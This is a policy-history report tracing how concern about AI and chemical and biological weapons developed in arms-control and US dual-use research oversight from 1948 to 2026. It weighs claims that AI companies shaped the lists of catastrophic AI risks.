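# Where concern about AI and weapons came from: biosecurity and arms-control work outside the AI companies

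## The question and the terms it needs

Governments that write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to name the same few catastrophes. An AI system might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or mount a large cyberattack, or people might lose control of a system that acts on its own. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow this pattern. A summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the same dangers in the European Union's code of practice, along with harmful manipulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, and all six of the American state bills it covers include CBRN weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a non-binding Chinese framework that covers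 loss of control as well as nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

People disagree about how weapons came to be on these lists. Some critics hold that the AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, steered governments towards the dangers that suited the companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge most plainly in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that executives talked up future catastrophe so that discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms would look small by comparison. He points out that even in 2021, official documents in Washington and Brussels did not count societal collapse among the risks of AI. He writes about existential risk in general and does not discuss weapons. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) discuss them in *Mind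 the Gap*, where they argue that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has hidden how armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting. They leave open whether anyone intended this.

Concern about these weapons is older than the AI companies. States opened a treaty against biological weapons for signature in 1972 and one against chemical weapons in 1993, whereas DeepMind began in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes decades of expert warnings about deliberate epidemics, a very large Soviet weapons programme and the anthrax letters of 2001, none of which involved AI. People who want far harsher rules use the same list of dangers. The campaign group behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a bill proposed on 4 December 2026, wants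 to ban the most dangerous systems outright, and it cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control.

These two positions can both be right. The worry about weapons may be old while the worry about AI and weapons is recent, and a company looking for a convenient danger could have picked one that others had already raised instead of inventing its own. Kayser-Bril's complaint is about how companies pick dangers, so old documents alone will not refute it.

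A company's present interest in an idea does not settle where the idea came from, either. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that companies which keep their models closed stand to gain if governments scrutinise models that anyone can download, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned of regulatory capture. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) defines regulatory capture as regulation coming to serve particular groups, often the regulated industry itself, at the public's expense. Anthropic's confidential draft of a US bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, shows how hard such influence is to identify. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more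 than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) says the threats that would count include cyberattacks and biological weapons. The law that California passed in 2025 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so on this point the company may have been following the state, even though the draft looks like a company writing its own list.

Cyberattack and loss of control have their own security histories, which matter here only as a comparison. Khlaaf and colleagues mention the long American dispute over export controls on encryption, which ended in the 1990s with looser rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the worry about losing control of machines to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. If all three concerns were that old, their age alone would hardly explain why they became more prominent together around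 2023.

### Terms

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when people made it for good ends but others could use it to do harm. Computers have long counted as dual-use. Khlaaf and colleagues note that the United States was restricting exports of high-performance machines to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Biosecurity is work to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, while biosafety, a neighbouring field, deals with accidents. Arms control means the treaties and institutions that limit or ban weapons, along with the diplomats, lawyers and scientists who serve them.

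This report refers throughout to two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened for signature in 1993, does the same for chemical weapons, and a standing body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), implements it. This difference affects the historical record, because an organisation with permanent staff and scientific advisers produces dated papers at regular intervals.

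CBRN covers four different kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Most concern about AI and weapons involves the biological and chemical kinds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that helps design proteins or other biological molecules. Sandbrink (2023) introduced this term in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

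Sandbrink noted that a small number of companies build the large language models, while universities as well as firms build design tools, which often circulate freely. Some design tools are restricted, such as AlphaProteo, a protein-design model that Google DeepMind shares only with selected researchers. This report does not count a drug-discovery firm that uses AI as an AI company. The difference in makers matters to the dispute because a rule about chatbots falls mainly on the companies suspected of shaping the rules, while a rule about design tools would fall largely on other people.

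### Two fears

Policy documents often use one phrase for two separate fears about AI and biological weapons. The first is that people who already have training and laboratories might use specialised design tools to make agents worse than any that exist. The second is that people without training might obtain known agents with a chatbot's help. Sandbrink distinguished the two in June 2023, arguing that language models mostly lower the barriers to misuse, while design tools mostly raise the ceiling of harm.

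The two fears involve different actors. Sandbrink's main example for the novice is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons although a virologist with a doctorate led the work. The group had money, intent and some of the written instructions, but part of what it lacked was the kind of know-how a good tutor supplies. His examples for the expert include governments. The United States never put the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, because they did not store well and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used the ones it made. If design tools made such weapons more predictable, states might find them more attractive. Sandbrink called most of this speculative, and a year later CNAS judged that AI had so far changed biological risk only marginally.

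They probably have different histories as well. Anyone who understood that computers could propose new molecules could have worried about the expert's tool years before the first useful chatbot. The concern about the novice's tutor builds on an older argument among biosecurity specialists about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down, but nobody could test a chatbot's effect on that barrier until chatbots existed. Sandbrink cites an experiment with a drug-discovery tool published in 2022 as evidence about design, and a one-hour exercise with students from 2023 as evidence about chatbots. So an early warning about computer-designed toxins doesn't show how long people have feared that a language model might coach a beginner.

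The distinction has become harder to see in practice. Sandbrink expected language models to let people use the design tools through plain language, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents can now operate specialised biological software for users. It also describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes capable people more efficient or makes the work possible for people with little knowledge. When the report appeared in February 2026, studies of uplift, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than with, for example, a web search, had given mixed results. Given these facts, it is reasonable for a law to cover both fears in one phrase, but that wording does little to show where either fear came from.

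### Five tests of independence

Saying that a concern arose independently of the AI companies makes several claims at once, and only some of them may be true of a given piece of work. Five questions separate these claims.

- When did someone first write the concern down? Recollections drift towards whatever later turned out to matter, so a dated text is worth more than an expert's memory of having worried. The text also has to connect AI, or at least computing, with weapons. The BWC itself does not qualify.

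- Who asked for the work? Whoever commissions a study chooses its question. A treaty body wants to know whether its treaty still covers what chemists can do, and a company wants to know whether it can release a product. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the general reason for caring about this. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, and who held that in a democracy technologists measure a risk while society decides how much of it to accept. In their view AI companies and "AI safety" organisations now do both.

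- Who paid? Money need not buy a conclusion to have an effect, because it decides which subjects get staff and years of attention. Industry and the state are not the only payers, either. Sandbrink worked at the University of Oxford, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded his doctoral research. If one funder supports many of the people who raise an alarm, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests.

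- Whose expertise did it use? A former weapons inspector knows what has stopped people from making weapons, and owes none of that knowledge to an AI company. What an unreleased model can do is another matter. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that where outside evaluators depend on access that firms control, those firms gain power over what evidence exists and which risks look important. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a related problem in universities, where researchers follow the industry's agenda because the industry has the computers, the money and much of the talent.

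- How did it reach policy? This is usually the hardest to trace. CSIS describes the current consensus as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies" and observes that the state bills which became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Presence on a list of contributors proves little: Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of the Chinese framework, as Sheehan and Singer report, alongside universities and government-linked institutes, and nobody can tell from that who proposed the passage on weapons. Some routes are clearer. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the OPCW as co-host, and a body that exists to carry out a treaty has its own reasons for taking up the subject.

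Governments can also influence companies, so the tests need dates. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025 and found that CBRN and cybersecurity gained attention in the last two years of that period. One explanation they offer for companies' priorities is that companies attend to whatever regulation covers. If so, policy would explain some of the industry's interest in weapons. They present their explanations as judgements, and a keyword search cannot distinguish cause from effect.

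### Predating and bypassing

A concern predated the AI companies if someone wrote it down before the companies became involved with it, and it bypassed them if it reached policy without them. People who reply to the critics usually show that the concern predated the companies and leave readers to assume that it also bypassed them.

A concern about AI and weapons can predate the AI companies and still reach lawmakers through them, as an invented case shows. In 2013 a toxicologist in a government laboratory writes a paper for a meeting of treaty experts, warning that software will one day propose poisons that appear on no control list. Her ministry requested and paid for the paper, and she relied on her own knowledge of toxicology. After the meeting, the paper goes into an archive. Ten years later a researcher at an AI company finds it and cites it in the company's safety policy. The company's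 lobbyists take that policy to officials who are drafting a law, and the officials copy the paragraph on weapons, including its footnote. Anyone who checks the footnote will find a paper written by a public servant in 2013 and may conclude that the companies played no part, but without the company the paper would still be in the archive.

Work can also bypass the companies without predating them. For example, a defence ministry might begin its own review in 2024, with its own scientists and budget, and put the results straight into a regulation. By then, however, its scientists would have been reading the companies' warnings in the newspapers for a year.

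Bypassing is possible even if AI companies took part in the debate, as they had by 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate hearing that AI might greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. Bypassing requires only that at least one path from the early work to a government decision would have existed without his testimony.

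## Weapons categories and dual-use research rules, from 1948 to today

### Four weapons, one label

On 12 August 1948, governments on the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect. They needed to agree which weapons were outside their remit, because a separate commission on atomic energy dealt with those. The definition includes all four types of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Its clause on future weapons does not cover a tool that helps someone make an existing type of weapon, which is the more common worry about AI.

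The General Assembly reaffirmed the definition in 1977, but states negotiated separate treaties for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The weapons stayed grouped together mostly because armies had to train and equip soldiers against all of them. During the Cold War, armies used abbreviations such as CBR and NBC for the group. CBRN became the usual abbreviation around 2000, when governments were planning for terrorists who might scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

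American criminal law may have helped the newer term spread. In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, and defined the phrase so broadly that it includes ordinary bombs. Prosecutors later used that law against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose bombs were made from pressure cookers. Officials who meant only poisons, pathogens and radioactive or nuclear material had reason to use a different term.

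Offices and budgets grew mostly after attacks. Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a year later Congress passed the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, which funded training for city emergency services. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which provided about $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines and vaccines against CBRN agents. The same year, the UN Security Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The European Union adopted a CBRN action plan in 2009, and in 2018 Congress formally authorized the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office.

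By the time governments began drafting rules for advanced AI, CBRN was already a standard category with dedicated staff and funding. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which warned of AI "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. Whatever had put AI on the agenda, an official listing its catastrophic misuses could have chosen that term without help from any AI company.

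### From accidents to deliberate misuse

The rules on dual-use research have a separate origin in laboratory safety. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They worried about accidents, such as a modified microbe escaping and causing disease, and the organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. The meeting led to safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. DiEuliis and colleagues say these are still the benchmark for biosafety, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft that would replace them with a policy for all biohazards. NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. Later administrations also made dual-use research rules a condition of funding,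 so those rules mainly bind people who take federal money.

Deliberate misuse became the main subject after 2001. In 2004 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink wrote it, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the study. The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them. They were experiments that would:

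- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect
- help an agent evade diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee sorted experiments by their results rather than by a list of organisms. It wanted universities' existing biosafety committees, which operated under the NIH guidelines, to do the first review. Every category concerns a physical agent or toxin, and none mentions software.

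The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, much as the committee had recommended. In 2007 the board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), and US policy kept a version of it until 2026. Parker (2024) gave a Senate committee the same history of the American system, from the 2004 report and the board, which both predate the AI companies, to the rules of 2017 and 2024.

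### The bird-flu papers

The board's best-known case came in 2011. Two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

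Many virologists objected that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. There was also no working system for sending the full papers only to people who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work, and the pause lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. At the end of March the board reversed itself after reading revised manuscripts, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. Before Fouchier could publish, the Dutch government made him obtain an export licence, and the export office could have stopped him, while the board could only make recommendations.

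The dispute came too late to change much. By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference, so the only choice left was how much to publish. The government issued its first DURC policy in the same week as the board's second vote. The policy moved the check earlier, to the agency's funding decision and the course of the research.

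### How a project comes under review

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded for dual-use research of concern (DURC). The 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a role in the process, including a review committee. Both used a three-part test: the project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, reviewers had to expect one of seven listed outcomes, and they had to judge that the research met the general definition of DURC.

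For example, testing a new diagnostic on a listed bacterium meets only the agent condition, and making an unlisted virus more transmissible meets only the outcome condition. Neither project would count, although the virus work might well be more dangerous. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, notes that institutions could choose to review other kinds of research, but that federal oversight would not cover it.

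Officials then built a separate set of rules for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) reported that the bird-flu dispute had led to a health department framework for weighing the benefits and risks of proposed research. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger property, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that much of this work carries no high risk. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers considered whether a pathogen was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and whether the project would enhance it. They did not start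 from a list of agents.

*Pandora Report* (2023), a biodefence newsletter, relays a *New York Times* account that NIH turned down a bird-flu proposal from Pennsylvania State University after it had passed the government's strictest review. The scientist who proposed the work said health officials mentioned the public controversy over a possible laboratory origin of Covid-19 when they advised him to do something else.

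None of these rules required review of a purely computational study. The lists named physical agents, and the 2017 framework covered creating, transferring or using a pathogen.

### Computational work enters the rules

In *Perspective*, DiEuliis (2022) of the National Defense University, a US military institution, advised scientists planning a risky gain-of-function experiment to check first whether a computer study or a harmless organism could answer their question. She also argued that denying people access to listed agents was becoming less useful as they learned to design organisms, a point a National Academies study had made in 2018. She wanted developers of AI tools for biology to assess the risks at the start, and gave the example of a drug-discovery algorithm that could also identify nerve agents.

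The article came out in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is good evidence that someone in the biosecurity field had connected the weakness of list-based rules with AI before chatbots became a public issue. But her example was a tool for trained chemists, not a chatbot, and an article by one scholar does not set rules.

The advisory board recommended changes to the rules in early 2023, and the White House then asked for comments. Several members of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, among others, expressed support, according to Pandora Report. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the earlier rules and sorted research into two categories.

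Category 1 kept the three-part test of the DURC policies but applied it to many more agents and toxins, including all those that federal law already restricts, the pathogens in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the next group down. The list of outcomes grew from seven to nine. Category 2 covered experiments that might make a pathogen with pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, as well as the revival of extinct ones. In both categories, reviewers had to consider outcomes they could "reasonably" anticipate, which the policy defines as those that specialists would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. This excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

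The scientist makes the first assessment and reports it with the grant application. If the agency is considering funding the project, the institution's review committee checks the assessment, weighs risks against benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks. The agency then evaluates the plan. For Category 2 research, the agency's parent department may also have to review it.

The policy addresses computational work near the end, under voluntary guidance. The U.S. government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research (research done on a computer), including work that uses artificial intelligence, if it could produce models "directly enabling the design of" an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. This applied regardless of who funded the research. Institutions were to consider whether the research should happen at all and, where appropriate, plan how to share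 results and datasets responsibly.

The passage wrote review of an AI model before release into biosecurity policy, but it was narrow and not binding. Its wording would cover a biological design tool that could directly enable the design of a pathogen, but would hardly fit a chatbot that explains laboratory technique to a beginner.

It is harder to say whether AI policy prompted the passage on models. The dual-use policy's stated basis is the 2022 biodefence strategy, a presidential memorandum on biological threats and a spending law, which suggests that it came from a separate biosecurity process. However, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote it, and a week earlier OSTP had published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which covers the screening of DNA orders. The 2023 AI order had called for that framework, so OSTP was already working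 on AI and biology together. The passage on models therefore came too late to show that the dual-use rules reached AI independently of AI policy.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order that called for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days and for federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" to be suspended in the meantime. The order mentions neither AI nor computational models, and its definition of such research covers work on an infectious agent or toxin.

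The deadline passed in September. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

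It also abandons the agent lists. A biological agent is now any microorganism, infectious material or component of one that can cause harm, along with biologically derived toxins, and the restrictions depend on what an experiment would do to the agent. Federal money may not support research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes with serious consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" achieve one of them may go ahead if an independent federal body agrees. The difference between those two phrases can therefore decide whether a project is eligible for funding. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion.

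On computational work the 2026 policy has three provisions:

- If someone proposes to create or modify a dangerous agent on the basis of computer work, the policy applies to the project.
- Purely computational research, including building models and using them to design novel agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". That means certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals, on security grounds.
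- OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

The new White House policy omits the 2024 advice that institutions should review risky models. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the policy as alluding to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. In practice, the new rules apply when somebody proposes to make the designed organism, but not to the design work itself.

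There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to build and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. But a design file is easy to copy, and someone could build from it without applying for an American grant. The policy also lists an "information hazard" among the serious consequences scientists must consider, which fits poorly with the exemption for models.

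Much of this is not yet in operation. One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, while another gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, covers notices up to mid-November and includes no NIH guidance on the policy. NIH had said that research it had already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready.

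### What AI policy took over

President Trump's 2025 order on biological research criticizes the Biden administration's oversight, but its central list comes from the Obama administration's 2012 DURC policy. The order's seven outcomes follow the policy's seven almost phrase for phrase and in the same sequence, which is strong evidence of borrowing. The outcomes appear again, slightly amended, in 2026.

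The AI order's warning about CBRN weapons has no such match in the DURC policies. The warning is about who might become able to make a weapon, whereas DURC reviewers look at what an experiment would produce. The term "dual-use" does not prove that the order's language came from the DURC policies either, since export-control officials also use it. The 2024 policy states that its use of the term does not indicate which export rules apply.

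Documents do show that AI policy took one measure, the screening of DNA orders, almost unchanged from biosecurity. In 2010, the US government first recommended that firms making DNA for laboratories check who is buying and what the sequence is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how industry turned this advice into standards, how the government revised it in 2023, and how the AI order then made screening a condition of federal research funding. The AI order also influenced biosecurity, by giving some force to advice that had been voluntary for thirteen years.

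The 2025 biological research order told OSTP to revise or replace the framework, and told agencies to make sure that the researchers they fund buy from suppliers who follow the new one. Its text supports the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which says the order renewed the funding rule, over *The Evolution*, which says the order cancelled it. The revision was due within 90 days but took until 5 November 2026.

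Nextgov reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined the call for mandatory screening in June 2026, when they signed an open letter asking Congress to require it. Screening had been in government guidance for sixteen years by then.

The evidence of copying is weaker for the most obvious resemblances. AI policies often name dangerous capabilities in advance, and have someone test for them and decide whether a model is fit for release. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, would have developers test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency. DURC reviewers also start from outcomes of concern and work towards a plan to reduce the risks. But regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors do much the same, so the shared steps are not evidence of copying. A citation would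 be evidence, as would a record that the same people drafted both sets of rules. The 2024 guidance on computational models comes closest to this, because officials applied the DURC method directly to AI, though only as advice and only for models that design biological agents.

Other parts of the DURC system fit AI badly. A list of pathogens can't cover a general-purpose language model, and biosecurity officials have now abandoned such lists. DURC review also begins with a proposal in which a scientist explains what the work is for. A language model has thousands of uses, and its developers often learn what it can do only after training it.

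Reliance on federal funding is probably the largest obstacle. The heaviest penalties specific to the 2026 policy are the loss of current funding and up to five years without new federal money for life-science research, which would have little effect on a company that takes no federal money. The U.S. government concedes in a footnote that stopping dangerous research at every American organisation would need further legislation. The DNA-screening policy of November 2026 has a similar gap, because it puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but, as the Congressional Research Service observes, not necessarily on the people who develop biological design tools or the AI models behind them.

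## Arms-control bodies and researchers look at AI, 2011–2021

American rules on dual-use research did not mention AI models until 2024. The people who oversee the chemical and biological weapons treaties took an interest in AI earlier, because a treaty has to cover what scientists invent after negotiations end.

Both conventions cover new discoveries by banning purposes instead of particular substances. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose, even if nobody has made it yet. Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion, and it means that the CWC already covers a poison designed by a computer. Inspection is harder, because governments have to declare certain listed chemicals and the plants that make them, and inspectors need to know what a weapons programme would look like. New science can make the lists and the inspectors' knowledge out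 of date, even though the ban still applies.

### The OPCW's scientific advisers

The CWC therefore provides for a Scientific Advisory Board at the OPCW. Its 25 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates, according to *Bio Plus X* (2019), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study by Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin. They answer questions from the OPCW's Director-General, bring in outside specialists through temporary working groups, and write a long review of science for the conference that states hold every five years to assess the treaty. The fourth of these reviews, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), drew on 27 meetings and workshops and 453 presentations.

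One temporary group worked on the convergence of chemistry and biology from November 2011 to November 2013. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2013) covers a meeting held in The Hague in that final month. Convergence is the arms-control term for fields drawing closer together in ways that affect weapons treaties. Manufacturers had begun to make chemicals with enzymes and engineered microbes. A plant using these methods might not look like a chemical works, so an inspector might not recognise what it could produce. It was also legally unclear whether a substance made by living cells was "produced by synthesis", a treaty phrase that helps decide which plants governments must declare. In 2018 the board was still advising that the phrase should cover any process.

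The 2011 debate was about vats and microbes, and it did not mark the start of the treaty bodies' interest in AI. But it probably helped make developments outside chemistry a normal subject for the board.

AI was on the agenda when the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board met in The Hague for five days in October 2017. The *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Sixth Session* (2017) lists an item on AI and its "potential application for chemical warfare agent verification", among others on laboratory methods and new equipment. Verification means checking that states are keeping to the treaty, so the item treated AI as something inspectors might use. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the Director-General, told the session that many of the immediate challenges facing decision-makers did not come from new technology. His example was chlorine, which armies first used in 1915 and which is hard to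 detect in samples taken after an attack.

### One sentence about misuse

The board's review appeared in April 2018. Of the roughly 350 paragraphs in its annex, 13 deal with computational chemistry, large-scale data analysis and AI. Most of the uses they describe are helpful. Calculations can predict how a nerve agent will break down or react with a decontaminant, which reduces the number of experiments with the agent itself, although chemists may still have to check the results in a laboratory. Data analysis can track chemicals through supply chains. Software that recognises objects in photographs might identify munitions or laboratory equipment for an inspector.

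The board noted that chemists had used AI since the 1950s and that recent advances had greatly increased its potential. It listed several uses, including predicting whether a chemical is toxic, discovering new chemicals and planning how to make them. It attached no warning to the list, though toxicity prediction and chemical discovery were the two abilities that mattered in the toxin-generation experiment three years later.

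Further on, in its recommendations, the board said that reliable AI tools are difficult to build. It also warned that AI had "dual-use potential", because it might give people access to procedures for producing toxic chemicals. The board asked the OPCW's staff to keep monitoring chemical applications of AI, including those with this potential. In the next paragraph, it noted that AI had attracted attention for its possible security risks and recommended a "watching brief".

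So the board treated AI partly as a threat but mainly as a tool. The summary at the front, which delegates were most likely to read, mentions AI twice, once as a way to improve verification and once in a list of fields to keep assessing. The board was blunter about drones, and in the same summary it advises monitoring them specifically to assess the risk that someone will develop them to deliver chemical weapons.

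The board identified the danger as access to methods rather than the invention of new poisons. That is closer to the later fear about chatbots than one might expect from chemists writing in 2018, but a single sentence is too little evidence to show what they meant. They may have had in mind software that plans chemical syntheses for professionals.

### The Swiss workshops

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, has run a workshop called Spiez CONVERGENCE every two years since 2014. Brockmann and colleagues describe the workshops as informal review meetings of technical, academic and policy experts. The informality is useful because participants don't have to agree on anything. At a formal treaty meeting, governments have to agree on what the report says, and a sceptical delegation can hold up a conclusion it dislikes.

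The workshops also had links to governments. Members of the OPCW board attended in 2014 and 2016, and the board listed those meetings among the sources for its 2018 review. The organisers briefed the Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.

There is less evidence that AI was an important subject at the Spiez workshops before 2021. *Bio Plus X* mentions the workshops in connection with 3D printing, which participants discussed repeatedly, and says that the Australia Group heard about 3D printing and the printing of living tissue "alongside other convergence topics". 3D printing raises a problem that AI shares. Much of what a manufacturer needs to know is in a digital file, and customs officers who can stop a machine at the border will not see an emailed file. But this worry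 was about the transfer of designs, and it doesn't show that anyone at Spiez was discussing software that could produce them.

### A treaty without a science board

The BWC had no equivalent of the OPCW's board. Brockmann and colleagues give a discouraging account of how its members kept up with science. Governments could submit papers to meetings of experts, but the same few did so each time. Scientists from industry and universities mostly had to make their points at side events. The convention had a permanent staff of three, none of them specifically responsible for reviewing science, and in 2018 one meeting had to finish early because member states had not paid their contributions. Most states said they favoured a better system but could not agree on what it should be.

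Debates about the BWC had long dealt with the convergence of biology and other fields, including chemistry, engineering and computer science. The meetings had covered drones and "cloud laboratories", companies whose robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet, but produced no concrete new guidance on either.

### *Bio Plus X*

SIPRI published *Bio Plus X* in March 2019 with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office. Researchers who worked on export controls and military technology wrote it, drawing on a session at the 2018 Stockholm Security Conference, three briefing papers by outside specialists, and interviews and correspondence with officials and with technical experts from companies, universities and research institutes. The X stands for 3D printing, AI and robotics, which were becoming more closely linked to biology.

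The AI they had in mind was the machine learning of 2018, which could recognise faces, read medical scans and find patterns in genetic data. They recognised that such systems needed large amounts of good data, failed in odd ways outside the conditions they were trained for, and reached conclusions that people could not easily explain.

The most frightening possibility *Bio Plus X* considers is a biological weapon that would harm only certain people. With enough genetic and medical records, an attacker might use AI to look for vulnerabilities specific to a particular person or group. Experts had feared such weapons for decades but thought them implausible, and a 2018 study by the US National Academies had suggested that they might be becoming more feasible. *Bio Plus X* repeats the suggestion but plays it down, arguing that only a determined organisation with a great deal of money and skill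 would attempt such a weapon, and that most people who want to kill someone in particular have simpler means, such as a gun.

AI might also make it easier to develop advanced biological agents, "at least theoretically", by helping a designer find changes that would make a pathogen more dangerous. The obstacle was turning a design into an organism. The designer would still need access to a laboratory, and would have to make the design work in living cells and then produce it in quantity. Each step took expertise that most terrorist groups lacked and would struggle to find.

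The last danger was the theft of genetic and health data, which companies were storing in growing amounts, often in the cloud. Thieves could use the data for fraud or extortion, and terrorists might conceivably use it to design a targeted weapon, if such a weapon was possible.

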